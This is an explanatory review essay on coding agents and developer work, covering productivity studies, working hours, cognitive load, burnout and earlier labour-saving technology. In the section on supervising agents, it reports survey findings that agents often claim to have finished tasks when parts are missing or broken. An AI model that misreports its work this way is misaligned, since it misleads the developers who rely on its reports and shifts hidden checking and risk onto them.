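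The tools also ranked differently at Microsoft and on GitHub. Microsoft engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in their own weeks without it. For Claude Code, the increase was 11%. On GitHub, developers who adopted Claude Code gained far more than those who adopted GitHub's agent. The different rankings probably have more to do with who used each tool, and for what, than with the tools themselves. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that Microsoft engineers may have used the two tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fits the company's way of working better.

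The researchers also asked attendees of an internal event about agents how their work had changed, and received 609 responses. One senior developer said that a coding assignment often took five to ten clarifying prompts, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes, but that "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task", such as reviewing pull requests or attending a meeting. This developer spent at least some of the time saved in writing code on the later work that Demirer and colleagues consider the bottleneck. Others used agents for changes they would previously have skipped, including one who split a huge test project into five files. People who attend such an event are probably keener on agents than most, and these quotations don't show how common either pattern is.

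*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) is the study that measures time. It covers Copilot inside code editors and followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025, before most of them had command-line agents. The researchers compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with their own weeks without it, so differences in skill or seniority can't explain the result. They also adjusted for the hours each person spent in code editors and web browsers. At equal hours, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest-use weeks than in weeks with no use.

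The engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' pull requests in those weeks, which suggests they did not take time from reviewing to write more code. They also don't seem to have split the same work into smaller pieces, because the increase in pull requests was largest, at 70%, for those that touched at least seven files. Engineers' use of Microsoft's AI assistant in programs such as Word and Excel had almost no relation to their pull requests, so the result probably doesn't just reflect weeks when they felt like using AI.

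Easier tasks remain a possible explanation. An engineer might use Copilot heavily in a week of simple, well-defined changes and avoid it in a week spent on one obscure bug. The number of files is only a rough measure of task difficulty. Heilman and colleagues accept that only a randomized experiment could settle this.

The researchers controlled for working hours, so they also can't say whether Copilot made people's working weeks longer or shorter. They found more pull requests and reviews per measured hour but didn't measure how much effort each hour took.

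### More coding or more of everything else?

The Harvard economists Chen and Stratton found little sign that AI tools had shifted engineers' time from routine code to planning, design and working with colleagues, which was one hope for the tools. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, they analysed about 17 million work items from 500 companies that use Jellyfish, a platform for tracking engineering work. They used a language model to label a sample of the items by type, then trained a smaller model to label the rest.

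Chen and Stratton classed a task as exposed to AI if it relied on coding and needed little knowledge of the company, such as changing a user interface. Security work and administration were not exposed. Before companies adopted AI, 54% of a worker's monthly tasks were exposed, and adoption raised this share by one percentage point. They conclude that the tools increase demand for code and don't move engineers toward strategic work.

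The conclusion is plausible, but the figure measures the share of tasks, not time. Suppose an engineer does 54 coding tasks and 46 others, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time each coding task takes, and she does 55 coding tasks and 45 others. Coding now takes 27.5 of her 72.5 hours, so its share of her time falls from 54% to 38%. She could use the 27.5 hours saved to do more tasks in the same mix, or work fewer hours, and the task share would be the same. Chen and Stratton's result counts against a big change in the mix of tasks, but it doesn't establish how engineers used the time. It also covers only interactive tools such as Copilot and Cursor, and the researchers warn that more autonomous agents may have very different effects.

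MIT Sloan describes a similar shift among open-source developers. Research on GitHub by Frank Nagle and colleagues found that developers with generative AI did more core coding and fewer non-coding tasks. Nagle sees this as people doing more of what they want to do and less of what they have to. If he is right, a developer could spend all the saved time coding and still have a more pleasant job. However, open-source contributors can often choose their tasks, while employees have less say over how they use the saved time.

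### Repairs and maintenance

Some of the time saved in writing code may be spent later, because code that takes minutes to produce can take much longer to understand and change. The person who changes it may not be the one who saved time.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, looked for this downside in open-source projects. They used difference-in-differences, comparing how each project changed after its first agent-written pull request with how similar projects without agents changed over the same period. They analysed projects separately according to whether developers had already used AI code editors, such as Cursor.

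| Average change after agents arrived | Agents were the first AI tool (401 projects) | AI editors came first (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +18% | +19% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

Agents produced a lasting increase in speed only in projects where they were the first AI tool. Complexity scores, which measure how hard code is to follow, rose both in those projects and in projects that already had AI editors, but the latter had no clear increase in output to make up for it.

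This contrast is uncertain because the group with earlier AI editors is small. Given the standard error, the true effect on commits in that group could be anywhere from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. The group's 19% rise in warnings could also be due to chance. Complexity in that group was already higher than in comparison projects two months before the first agent-written pull request, so agents may not have caused all of the increase in complexity.

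Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure how long anyone later spent on the more complex code. If it makes each future change even slightly slower, part of the time an agent saves one developer will be lost months later, possibly someone else's. Studies of a few months would miss most of this loss. At Microsoft, the rise in merged pull requests did not clearly fade over four months, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that this is too short to detect a slow decline and that they may have missed drawbacks such as added complexity.

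Companies may also fare better than open-source projects. According to Jellyfish, a preliminary paper by Chen and Stratton on 100,000 engineers found that AI made coding faster and that code quality didn't seem to suffer. Jellyfish also says business results have yet to catch up.

The time one developer saves can also immediately become extra work for someone else. Scientific American reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found engineers helping colleagues finish software made by "vibe coding", or prompting an AI for code without examining it closely. Some open-source projects have also reported more low-quality AI-written submissions, which take up their core developers' time.

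### Work that is worth less

Developers can also spend saved time on things that weren't worth doing before. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Suppose someone used to finish one task a day and now finishes three, and the day's work is worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. The two extra tasks are then worth 0.4 to 1 old task together, so each is worth 20% to 50% of an old one. This is only an illustration, since the medians may not describe the same person, and few people can work three times as fast at everything. The answers are also self-reported, and developers badly misjudged their speed in METR's first trial. Still, it makes sense that the extra work would be worth less, because people usually do their most valuable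 tasks first.

App stores offer a rough test of whether the additional software is useful to other people. Demirer and colleagues found that 30,000 to 50,000 new apps appeared in Apple's store each month from 2023 to early 2025, rising to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Among new browser extensions on the Chrome Web Store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

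Many of the new apps may be poor. But even good apps could go unnoticed when twice as many compete for users' limited attention, and three months is a short time to find an audience. These stores also leave out the software that companies write for their own use, which many developers work on.

Developers' own reports are also mixed. Harris (2026) reports in *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’* that Atlassian's 2026 survey found uneven gains and growing frustration. Harris says the results suggest that AI helps with coding but that teams also need to fix friction in the rest of their work. Atlassian sells software for managing that other work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, although Demirer and colleagues' data point the same way.

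Opinions differ on whether better agents would remove the friction. An essay from AI as Normal Technology divides software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. It argues that AI shortens the building, but that more capable models alone won't overcome the obstacles to automating the other two parts. Demirer is more optimistic about at least part of the problem. He told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are technical, mechanical tasks that people have to do because AI isn't yet good at them. Better agents could take over those tasks, just as current agents have taken over much of the work of preparing a pull request. But someone at the online shop would still have to decide whether customers need a date filter.

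## Do developers with agents work longer hours or take on more?

Developers with agents generally take on more work. Their hours may have grown too, but the best measurements suggest hours have risen much less than output. There is little evidence on hours, because most studies of developers count commits and pull requests, while most studies of hours cover workers in general and end before agents became common.

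### Eight months at one company

The best-known evidence that AI adds to people's work comes from *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article by two researchers at UC Berkeley's business school. From April to December 2025, they studied a US technology company of about 200 people that paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. They observed people at work two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 interviews across engineering, product, design, research and operations.

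The researchers found that people worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked at more times of the day, often without being asked.

Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering work, so engineers had to review, correct and guide what these colleagues produced. They coached people who were vibe-coding and finished pull requests that others had left half done, often after a Slack message or a quick chat at someone's desk. At the online shop, a product manager might now prompt an agent for the date filter instead of asking the developer. The developer no longer has to write the filter, but she may have to work out why it fails, and that work isn't in the issue tracker.

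Work also spread into breaks and evenings. Sending a prompt takes so little effort that people did it during lunch, in meetings or while a file loaded. Some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. For example, a developer could start an agent on the date filter before lunch, then spend lunch wondering whether the tests had passed. Some people realized only later that their breaks had become less restful.

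People also kept more tasks going at once. Some wrote code by hand while AI generated another version, and some ran several agents in parallel or revived tasks they had long put off. In METR's follow-up trial, developers also often worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran.

One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but told the researchers that "you don't work less. You just work the same amount or even more."

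### How far the fieldwork goes

Observation is a good way to learn about habits that people might not think to mention in a survey, such as prompting over lunch. Ye also told Laura Counts, who interviewed her for the business school, that the researchers had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI increases work. And because the company didn't require AI use, the study is decent evidence that work can expand without such a rule. (Informal pressure is another matter, since people also came to expect more speed from one another.)

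But the researchers had no comparison group. If the company was growing or short of staff, people might have taken on more work even without AI. The researchers also asked people what had changed since AI arrived, so part of the evidence depends on memory.

The company may also be unusual. Its employees had broad access to AI and, according to the article, adopted it enthusiastically. Another company, such as a bank, might not let a designer submit code at all. Many of the interviewees were not developers. Ranganathan and Ye also mostly write "many" or "some" instead of giving counts, so it's unclear how common each pattern was even at this company. Both the article and the interview with Ye describe the research as in progress, and no full paper seems to have followed.

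Some accounts of the study make it sound more quantitative than it is. Willison (2026) calls it a "study of 200 employees", but 200 is the size of the company. Scientific American wrote that employees "worked more hours", whereas Ranganathan and Ye wrote that they extended work into more hours of the day. Someone who answers a prompt at nine in the evening but takes a longer lunch spreads work over more of the day without working more hours. The article has no measurements of hours, output or fatigue, so any percentage attributed to it must come from elsewhere.

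### Measured hours among workers in general

In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park, Xiao and Zhang (2025) found that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, working time rose more in occupations more exposed to AI. A move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week, about 11% of the sample's average of 35.2 hours. They used the American Time Use Survey for 2004 to 2023, in which each person accounts for one day in 15-minute intervals. They estimated each occupation's exposure by having a language model compare the occupation's tasks with the text of AI patents.

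Using AI probably didn't cause all of this. If half the people in the exposed jobs used AI, nobody in the other jobs did, and only users' hours changed, each user would have worked an extra 7.5 hours a week, at a time when the tools were new. Jiang and colleagues offer some explanations that don't depend on workers using AI themselves, such as closer monitoring by employers and weak bargaining power. But they measured exposure, not use, so something else that happened to these occupations in 2023 could also be responsible. The study is also a poor guide to developers, because the main sample leaves out the technology sector and the data end before coding agents spread.

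For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 about their AI use and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations, including software development. Using difference-in-differences, they compared AI chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they found no change in users' recorded hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%, or about 48 minutes in a 40-hour week.

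In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that chatbots saved people 3% of their time on average, and found no significant change in hours in any of the occupations. If people had used all the saved time to go home early, their hours should have fallen by about 3%, which is outside the range consistent with the data. Most seem to have filled the time with other work. In the 2024 survey, 85% of users said they had moved saved time to other tasks, while fewer than 10% said they had taken more breaks or leisure.

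The official records behind these results may miss unpaid overtime, such as a prompt sent after dinner. The workers used chatbots, and the records end in December 2024, before most developers had agents. A tool that saves workers much more than 3% of their time could lengthen or shorten their hours.

The Danish study is still better evidence about the effect of using AI, because it compares users with non-users. This comparison could miss a change that lengthened the workday for everyone in an occupation, including people who didn't use a chatbot. But the 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark stayed at about 20%, so there was probably no large change of this kind.

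### Developers' evenings and weekends

The best data on developers come from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers didn't have timesheets, so they used the times when developers made commits, opened pull requests and wrote reviews.

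| Monthly average per developer | January–April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 21.2 | 43.4 |
| Days with any activity | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Weekend days with any activity | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Share of activity outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |

Activity counts as outside usual hours if it is more than five hours from a reference time based on that developer's own weekdays in 2024.

Pull requests doubled, while active days rose by 8%. He et al. estimate that the extra days explain at most about a fifth of the rise in pull requests. The average developer went from one active weekend day every three and a half months to one about every seven weeks. That is a large relative increase, but from a very low level, and the average may include a few people who work most weekends.

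Even these modest increases probably overstate the change in hours, because every extra pull request leaves another timestamp. Suppose a developer works from nine to five and leaves timestamps at eleven and three. If an agent helps her finish two more changes, at ten and at half past four, the gap between her first and last timestamps grows from four hours to six and a half, even though she worked the same hours. At the company, this gap grew by about 40 minutes after developers adopted AI, and extra timestamps could explain some or all of that growth.

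The rise in the share of activity outside usual hours is harder to dismiss, because a proportional increase in activity throughout the day would leave that share unchanged. Agents committing code overnight don't seem to be the cause either, since the researchers found the same pattern when they counted only opened pull requests and written reviews, which they say agents don't author.

The doubling target could have lengthened hours even without AI. To allow for this, He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted AI with coworkers who faced the same target in the same month but hadn't adopted it. Adoption was still associated with about 31% more active weekend days and a two-percentage-point increase in the share of activity outside usual hours. However, developers chose when to adopt AI, so busy periods could explain part of these increases.

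A vendor's figures point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Multitudes, a company that helps businesses track their engineering work, assessed more than 500 developers in 2025. According to Scientific American, they merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside their ordinary hours. The magazine notes that Multitudes' report doesn't prove AI caused the changes. The figures also aren't evidence that work moved into the evening, because if all commits rose by 27.2%, as pull requests did, the share made out of hours would have fallen by about 6%.

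Even one person's commit times can be hard to interpret. A developer's analysis on the site Cyberchitta compares commits from June to November 2022, before the developer worked with AI, with those from November 2024 to April 2025. The early commits came in intense bursts with gaps between them, and the later ones came steadily each day. Individual hours of the day accounted for 2.5% to 11% of commits in the first period, while most working hours accounted for 4% to 8% in the second. This could reflect the workday with fewer natural pauses that Ranganathan and Ye describe, but the developer could equally be working the same hours as before and finishing pieces of work more regularly. A lot else may also have changed in two years.

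### More work in the same day

If extra days explain at most a fifth of the rise in pull requests at He's company, most of it came from developers doing more per active day, when they went from 1.4 pull requests to 2.5. They don't seem to have split the same work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Some of the extra lines may be wordier AI-written code, but the number of files in each pull request held steady, which also suggests that developers weren't splitting up their work.

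Some people also took on different work. When managers at the company adopted AI, their pull requests rose by about 86%, more than for any other group. He and colleagues think AI let managers who had written little code contribute more, much as designers and product managers did in the Berkeley study. The managers may have dropped other work to make time for coding, but the researchers had no data on meetings, design or mentoring.

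Commit and pull request counts miss much of what people do with agents. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) linked agent use to commits for 404 engineers at JetBrains over five weeks. It measured use in tokens, the small units of text that models process. Up to about two fifths of an engineer's token use did not vary with that week's commits. Some of this was probably waste, such as failed attempts, but some of it was other work. A separate survey covered 412 JetBrains employees. In 89% of the cases described by people in technical roles, they had used an agent that week for something besides writing code, such as research, analysis or planning. Employees also used agents for tasks outside their usual work and for tasks they would otherwise have put off.

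The JetBrains survey also supports the Berkeley account of engineers handling their colleagues' AI-assisted work. Of those who answered, 55% dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and this took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. That is 4% of a 40-hour week, which could cancel a small time saving elsewhere. These are estimates by employees of a company that sells coding agents, and they may have misjudged which material was AI-generated.

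Workers in general report some of the same effects, though less often. In the Danish survey, 12% of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote AI said AI had created new workloads. Some did more of their existing tasks, and a slightly larger group took on new ones. Software developers, for instance, described giving AI coding assistants feedback and examples from their projects. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 4% also reported new workloads because of AI.

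This extra work seems to conflict with the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which most developers said agents had reduced their workload. Perhaps most developers do have less to do, and the companies researchers have studied closely are exceptions. Or the developers surveyed may have been thinking of the effort each task takes, without counting the tasks they have added.

Ye's interviews make the second explanation more plausible. When people talked about particular moments of working with AI, they described momentum and new abilities, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier and less able to switch off. Survey answers may therefore depend on whether a question brings to mind particular moments or the work as a whole. Enjoyment could also matter, since 72% of the developers in Wu's survey said agents made coding more enjoyable, and people may not count a task they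 chose and liked as part of their workload. A developer who finishes the date filter by noon, spends the afternoon on a tool she has wanted to build for years, and goes home at the usual time could truthfully say that the agent made her job lighter.

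## Is supervising agents more tiring than writing code?

Supervising an agent is probably more demanding per hour than writing code by hand. A task may still take less effort in total because it is finished sooner, and most developers say agents lighten their work. The evidence is indirect because most studies of mental load cover chat assistants and autocomplete, and hardly any compare supervising an agent with writing the same code by hand.

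### How to measure mental load

Nobody can observe cognitive load directly. The simplest way to estimate it is to ask people how hard they found a task. The best-known questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index, has them rate six things, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Some researchers instead ask only one question about difficulty.

Asking developers how demanding their work is is easy, and it is the only way to learn how the work feels to them. But they answer from memory, and two people may rate the same effort differently, one as "very demanding" and the other as "moderately demanding". A developer who finished a task quickly and well may also remember it as easier than it was.

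A detection response task measures mental load without relying on memory. While someone works, a small device gives a signal every few seconds, and the person presses a button on noticing it. This takes a little attention, so when the main task is using most of the person's mental capacity, the press comes later or not at all. Researchers developed the method largely to measure driver distraction. It can detect strain at a given moment, but not what caused it or how tired the person will be by evening.

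### Reading code with an AI's help

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to test whether a chatbot makes code easier to read. The participants were 20 students from two university courses that use Java. Each student read six programs of about 30, 45 or 70 lines. For three of them, the student had Google's Gemini open in a browser on a second screen and could ask it anything. After a few minutes, the students lost access to Gemini and answered four multiple-choice questions about the program, with the code still visible. Then they filled in the questionnaires.

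During the reading and the quiz, a small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and each time the student pressed a button worn on the thumb. Reactions were 11.2% slower on tasks with AI (12.7% during the reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when nobody had AI). Typing prompts doesn't explain the slower reactions, because the researchers left out those recorded while a student was typing. However, students' questionnaire ratings of workload and difficulty did not clearly differ between tasks with and without AI.

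Despite the extra load, the students understood the code no better with AI, averaging 3.22 correct answers out of four with it and 3.23 without. But they got full marks on about half of all tasks, so the quiz was too easy to detect much of a benefit, and AI might help more with harder code.

White and colleagues think AI gave students a second task. Besides understanding the program, they had to read Gemini's explanation and decide whether to believe it. Most students used the explanation as a guide and checked it against the code. About a quarter mostly read the explanation instead of the code, and one of them said they had "missed a lot of vital information". The slower reactions may have lasted into the quiz because students who had only skimmed the program had to work it out then.

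The evidence that AI increased load is stronger than the evidence that students didn't notice. With only 20 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings. Students also gave their ratings after the quiz, which they always took without AI, so they may have been thinking mainly of the quiz. White and colleagues acknowledge that more load isn't necessarily bad, because students may have been thinking harder about the code. An 11.2% slower reaction also doesn't mean that the work was 11.2% more tiring.

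Like these students, a developer supervising an agent reads code she didn't write, along with an AI's account of it, and has to decide whether the two match. But while the students only had to understand an existing program, she has to judge whether new code does what she wanted, often across several files, and she will be responsible for it afterwards. She is also more experienced, and her agent probably runs in her editor or terminal, so she may find the AI itself less distracting.

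The experiment also compared reading with AI to reading without it, and didn't measure how demanding writing code is. But a developer who delegates the date filter at the online shop mostly replaces writing with reading.

### How harder work can feel lighter

The strongest evidence that agents lighten developers' work is a survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 83% of developers reported a lighter workload and 72% reported less mental effort. The developers were describing agents rather than chatbots, and had used them for a median of 12 months. The researchers recruited them in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys. They received 583 submissions and discarded about two thirds, including duplicates and responses that arrived suspiciously fast.

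But 63% of respondents also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. The activities that most often got these ratings were:

- making sense of code that somebody or something else wrote (59%)
- keeping track of what had changed in different files, sessions or agents' work (58%)
- not knowing whether the output was right and nothing was missing (57%).

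Half of all respondents reported a lighter workload and also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. People who gave that many high ratings were only a little less likely than others to report a lighter workload. By a rough calculation from the published figures, 79% of them did, compared with about 90% of everyone else.

Both answers can be true because workload is a total, while these ratings describe how hard an activity is while it lasts. In the earlier date filter example, which uses invented figures, a change takes four hours by hand, including one hour of checking, and two and a half hours with an agent, including one and a half hours of checking. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an hour of checking takes 8 units of mental effort and an hour of anything else takes 5.

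| | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per change | 23 | 17 |
| Effort per hour | 5.75 | 6.8 |
| Effort in a week of ten changes | 230 (40 hours) | 170 (25 hours) |
| Effort in a 40-hour week | 230 (10 changes) | 272 (16 changes) |

The agent cuts the effort per change by 26%, so the developer could truthfully tell a survey that it has reduced the mental effort of her tasks. But each hour takes 18% more effort. If she still works 40 hours, she finishes six more changes and ends the week more tired than before. To use less effort than she did by hand, she would have to stop at 13 changes.

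This result holds only if checking is harder than the work it replaces. If both took the same effort per hour, a full week with agents would be as tiring as one without them. Wu and colleagues report no ratings for writing code by hand, so their survey can't show that checking is harder. Some developers may find an hour of debugging their own code as demanding as an hour of checking.

Problems with the agents' work probably make supervising them more tiring. In the survey, 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% said they often got output that was plausible but wrong. A developer who has seen this several times can't relax when an agent reports success. She has to look for missing parts as well as check the code the agent wrote, and a missing part of the date filter won't appear in the list of changed lines.

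### Rating each task as it happens

People may judge agents by an overall impression, and at one company, ratings of individual tasks gave a different answer. *Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 developers for four days in the second quarter of 2025 at two Californian offices of the business software company SAP. The developers recorded on paper each task's start and end times, whether they used generative AI, and how much mental load they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. They recorded 382 tasks, which typically took about 50 minutes each.

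Developers rated tasks with AI about one point higher than tasks of the same length and broad type without it. That is a fairly large difference. Longer tasks also got higher ratings, but a task would have needed to be more than two hours longer to raise the rating as much.

When asked about AI in general, the same developers tended to agree that it made work less mentally demanding. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that people base such overall judgements on many experiences and give extra weight to recent or memorable ones. For example, a developer may remember when AI quickly found a bug but forget the time spent correcting its code.

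Another explanation is that the developers used AI for harder tasks. The researchers adjusted for whether a task was mostly development, mostly collaboration or something else, but a development task could be anything from renaming a button to tracking down an obscure bug. If developers saved AI for the obscure bugs, tasks with AI would get higher ratings even if AI made each of them easier. This could account for the whole difference. In separate sessions, the researchers chose the tasks, so developers couldn't save AI for the hard ones. In those sessions, GitHub Copilot reduced perceived workload when developers used it in a way that suited the task.

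The developers also wore wristbands that measured their heart rate, sweat and skin temperature. After the researchers accounted for AI use and the type and length of task, heart rate and sweat did not clearly help predict the load that developers reported, while skin temperature helped slightly. The wristband data therefore couldn't show whether the ratings reflected real strain.

In the student experiment, reactions slowed but ratings of mental load hardly changed. The SAP developers reported a higher load, but their physiological measurements showed little sign of it. White and colleagues argue that questionnaires can't detect the load that AI adds. The SAP results may be a counterexample, unless the developers' higher ratings only reflect harder tasks.

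### Change over six months

For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 158 professional engineers in October 2024 and 95 of them again in April 2025 to see whether their experience of AI had changed. Most used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and few would have had the kind of agent that became popular later in 2025.

In April 2025, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. Reviewing was the only one of six activities that took more time on average, and the increase was small (3.15 on a five-point scale where 3 meant no change). Among people who answered both surveys, work shifted further from creating code toward checking it. Vella and Blincoe call directing an AI, evaluating its output and correcting it "supervisory engineering work", and think some of the time saved elsewhere goes into it.

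Vella and Blincoe found that respondents felt productive in both surveys but that their experience of the work had worsened, especially in cognitive load and flow. The questionnaire defined flow as being able to concentrate without interruption. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that developers generally find that AI helps with cognitive load. Both descriptions could be right if the ratings started out favourable and became less so.

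Such a decline could mean that the relief is partly due to novelty. People may also have given AI harder work as they grew more confident, which could raise their load even though AI made each task easier. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group and the tools changed between surveys. Respondents who answered twice also went from using about two AI tools to three on average, which may itself have been distracting.

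### Being responsible for code you didn't write

Worry can also make a job tiring, and cognitive load doesn't include it. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a Danish company that makes software for public health, government and tax. The company had begun introducing AI about a year earlier, and most of the engineers in the study used Claude Code.

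All ten software engineers said they felt anxious about being accountable for what AI had produced, and seven reported a heavier cognitive load. Only one of the 11 people in other roles, such as testing, architecture and management, reported a heavier load. The researchers suggest that engineers are affected most because AI takes over the part of the job where they use their skill.

One engineer had to make notifications work on both Android and Apple phones and had no idea how. He said that knowing Claude would analyse the problem and propose solutions had taken away the stress of facing it the next day. But he then wondered whether the solution would work and whether he could stand behind it. "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong," he said. Working with an agent moves his worry from the start of a task, when he doesn't know what to do, to the end, when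 he doesn't know whether the agent got it right.

The anxiety also creates work. Another engineer, who reads AI-written code line by line because he is accountable for it, said AI had not eased his cognitive load. A colleague said the work would be "a lot faster" if engineers weren't responsible for the code. Checking less would reduce this strain but shift the risk to the people who rely on the software.

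Some engineers had also lost the part of the job they liked. One described going from an engineer who writes code to one "who prompts an AI and then reads the code". Work can be tiring because it is dull as well as difficult, although opinions on working with agents are mixed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about a quarter of respondents said both that agents had made coding more enjoyable and that they had reduced their satisfaction with the work.

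We can't tell from these ten out of ten interviewees how common the anxiety is among developers, because they volunteered, the interviewer asked directly about their concerns, and one mention was enough to count. The company also works under strict legal requirements, and its rules on AI were unclear, so some people didn't know what they were allowed to do. A mistake in tax software can be far more serious than a date filter that misses an order. But the worry isn't confined to this company. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% of respondents worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

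### Several agents at once

So far this section has compared writing one change with supervising one agent. But Simon Willison can run four agents at once, and he is exhausted by late morning.

A developer who writes the date filter by hand can keep one problem in mind for an hour or more. If she is running four agents, each time one finishes she has to recall what she asked for, what she had already checked and what worried her about it, and another agent finishes just as she has it clear. White and colleagues accounted for the effect of switching in their experiment. Each student read both programs of the same length one after the other, because constant switching between lengths might have raised the load by itself.

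Running several agents also leaves a developer fewer pauses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each run takes 20 minutes and she needs five minutes to check the result and give the next instruction. With one agent, she is busy for 12 minutes an hour and can rest or do something else for the remainder. With four agents, suppose she also needs a minute before each check to remember where the task stood. If no two agents finish together, she is busy for about 55 minutes an hour and makes nine checks instead of two or three. She gets almost four times as much done, which is a strong reason to run several agents, but she has little time to recover between decisions.

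Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, makes a similar argument about AI tools in general, saying that developers who use them make more small decisions per task and often switch between prompting and reviewing. The column draws on eight sources, seven of them blogs and other posts by practitioners, so it is good evidence that people complain about this but weaker evidence that the problem is widespread.

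In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work, and that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working. The correlations were modest, at 0.34 and 0.37, and the cause could run either way, since someone who already dislikes the job may find everything about it more demanding.

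None of these studies compares a developer running one agent with the same developer running four, so it isn't clear how much each additional agent adds to the strain. Willison's experience may also be unusual, since six of the seven people in METR's study of its own staff's transcripts averaged about one and a half agents or fewer. Developers who choose how many agents to run can stop adding them when the work becomes too tiring, though that is harder if colleagues or managers expect the output of four agents.

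### Burnout

If supervising agents is exhausting, burnout might be rising among developers. Burnout is more than being tired at the end of a day. DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, measures it with four questions about the previous three months, listed in its *Survey Questions*. Respondents say how far they felt burned out, indifferent or cynical about their work, and ineffective, and how far their feelings about work harmed the rest of their lives.

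Many developers are unhappy at work. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 33% of the 18,876 people who answered a question on job satisfaction were not happy at work, while 22% were happy. The other 45% were in between, a group Stack Overflow labels "complacent". Stack Overflow also reports that respondents had become less happy. But unhappiness isn't burnout, since someone can be unhappy because of low pay or a bad manager without being exhausted.

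Lenny's Newsletter (2026), a tech industry publication, found that burnout had risen by 11 percentage points in a year among the tech workers it surveyed. About half of them felt that AI had made them more capable and confident, while the other half felt shaken by it and less sure of their value. This split predicted how people felt about their careers better than their role, seniority or company size did.

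Supervising agents is not the only possible explanation for this. Stack Overflow says innovation and uncertainty may make it hard for people to feel comfortable in their jobs. Its sample also isn't random, so a change between years may partly reflect who answered. AI could also cause burnout without adding to anyone's mental load, for example by making people afraid of losing their jobs. The division Lenny's Newsletter found seems to be more about this fear than about tiring work.

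Comparing developers who use agents with those who don't wouldn't settle the question either. Overworked developers may turn to agents for help, which would make agents look harmful even if they brought some relief. The few professional developers who don't use agents are also probably unusual in other ways. An employer could get a better answer by giving a new agent to some randomly chosen teams a few months before the rest, and asking every team DORA's four questions throughout.

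## Did earlier labour-saving technologies lighten work?

Earlier labour-saving technologies often made individual tasks lighter, but whether people then worked less depended on other things. Paid workers' annual hours in rich countries roughly halved between 1870 and 2000. But housewives' hours barely fell while electricity and washing machines spread, and in the 1990s British employees worked harder per hour as their workplaces changed. We can't predict the effect of coding agents from these cases, but they cover decades, whereas most studies of agents cover months.

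### Housework

In *More Work for Mother*, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan (1985) argued that modern women spent as much time on housework as women in colonial America, because household machines mainly replaced work that men, children and servants had done, and because standards of cleanliness rose. In her account, the American housewife of 1950 produced alone what a housewife a century earlier had needed a staff of three or four to do.

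Suppose a weekly wash takes eight hours, split equally between a housewife and a maid. A machine cuts it to four hours, so the family lets the maid go, and the housewife still spends four hours a week on washing. If the family then gets used to clean clothes twice a week, she spends eight. The machine has halved the time per wash, and her washing time has doubled. (The numbers are invented.)

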